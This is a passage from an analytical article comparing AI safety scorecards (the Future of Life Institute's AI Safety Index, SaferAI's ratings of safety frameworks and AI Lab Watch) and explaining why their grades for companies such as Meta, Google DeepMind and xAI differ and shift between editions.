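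The ranking can't show how openness affects safety. Krishan observes that the first four are American companies with closed models, while the open-weight developers are near the bottom. But xAI, a closed American company, ranks between Alibaba and DeepSeek. Tegmark said he couldn't tell whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have been in the field longest. No analysis of the scores could separate these explanations, because there are only nine companies and their nationality, wealth, age and openness overlap.

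Tests of models are better evidence on that question. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. This broadly supports the index, but it doesn't address Mistral's point about controls that customers add later.

Releasing a model's weights is also different from disclosing how the company built it. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only what developers disclose, not how safe their models are. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Mistral a 0 for describing how it acquires training data, because the company tells customers that it doesn't discuss its training datasets. Outsiders can examine Mistral's models for dangerous behaviour, as the company says, but they can't find out from Mistral what data it used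 to train them. The 0 is easier to interpret than an F in the AI Safety Index, because people grading disclosure can count silence as a failure without guessing what the company hasn't disclosed.

### Why two scorecards disagree about Meta and Google

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, has a much narrower scorecard than the AI Safety Index. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, such as whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept. Each criterion gets 0% if the framework doesn't mention it and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise earns more than a phrase like "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second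 with 33% and Cohere last with 8%.

Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. On AI Lab Watch, another scorecard from 2025, Meta scored 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Google DeepMind's score is therefore about the same on both scorecards, while Meta's is about four times higher on the first.

Stelling and colleagues explain that their score depends on explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes in more detail how an AI could contribute to a catastrophe and how the company will monitor models after release, while Google's uses more discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch also counts what companies do outside their frameworks. In a July 2025 copy of the site, its creator, Stein-Perlman (2025), gives Google 26% for planning for dangerous capabilities and 13% for sharing information about risks, and gives Meta 0% on both. Both scorecards could be right, because a company can write a fairly specific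 framework and do little else.

Meta's lead in SaferAI's ranking is also too small to mean much:

| SaferAI score | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |

The four dimensions count equally. If risk treatment, which covers the actual safeguards, had about 32% of the weight instead of 25%, and the other three shared the rest, Google would be ahead. Deciding whether a vague passage deserves 25% or 50% also takes judgement. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can dispute them. The AI Safety Index publishes nothing similar for its reviewers' individual grades.

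SaferAI's method also has limits. A company gets credit for promising a process even if the process is badly designed, and it may not keep the promise. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had committed to share in its framework. A company may also do more than its framework describes. The list leaves out companies with no framework, so Cohere is last with 8%, while Mistral, which promised a framework and never published one, doesn't appear. SaferAI helped the Emirati firm G42, which ranks third, write its framework, as the paper discloses.

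These scorecards share some of their evidence, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research for Existential Safety. Its reviewers still do their own grading. In Safety Frameworks, they gave Google a C and Meta a C-, the reverse of SaferAI's order, but ranked the other companies that appear in both scorecards in the same order as SaferAI. They were also reading newer frameworks, because Google and Meta had both published new versions in April 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and the percentages in the 2025 paper describe frameworks that several companies have since replaced.

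### Can readers compare one edition with the next?

The institute says it keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time. It kept all 35 from December 2025 and added two to Current Harms, on safety incidents and military use, which brought that category from seven indicators to nine. Mistral joined the list of companies, xAI stopped answering the survey, and the panel had one new member.

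The new indicators can't fully explain xAI's drop from a D to an F, which means a loss of at least 0.2 points however the institute rounded the earlier score. If all the indicators counted equally, xAI's overall score would have fallen by only 0.16 points even if it had a perfect record on the old seven and zero on the new two. Unless the reviewers gave the new indicators extra weight, xAI must also have done worse on the old ones, or the reviewers must have judged it more strictly.

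The panel may have become stricter. If all seven reviewers graded every domain and the new member graded a full letter lower than their predecessor, every company's score would fall by 1/7, or 0.14. The order would stay the same, but companies near a grade boundary, such as OpenAI, would drop a grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, and if the institute also rounded down in December, its score may have dropped by as little as 0.02.

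Changes of rank need the same care, because a company can rise when other companies' scores fall. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and its grade improved from a D to a D+. If the institute rounded down, Meta's old D implies a score of at least 1.0. The two companies that were directly above it, xAI and Z.ai, have since fallen to 0.65 and 0.88, so Meta would now be fourth even if it hadn't improved.

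Other scorecards have the same difficulty. SaferAI's first edition, in 2024, counted all of a company's public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models. In a later edition, Stelling and colleagues counted only safety frameworks, partly because large companies publish so much more than small ones. A company that had published a lot of research but only a thin framework could lose points between the two editions without changing anything it does.

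Scores can also change a lot while the criteria stay the same. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a sheet from its July 2025 edition that follows SaferAI's structure, gave Meta 69% for modelling how risks could lead to harm. That component supplied about 28 of Meta's 33 points for risk identification, the highest score of the five companies listed. In the later SaferAI paper, Meta scores 41% for the same component and 23% for risk identification overall, behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta revised its framework that July, so the text may have become weaker, or the graders may have read it differently. Having the same graders score both versions again, without knowing which came first, could show which explanation is right.
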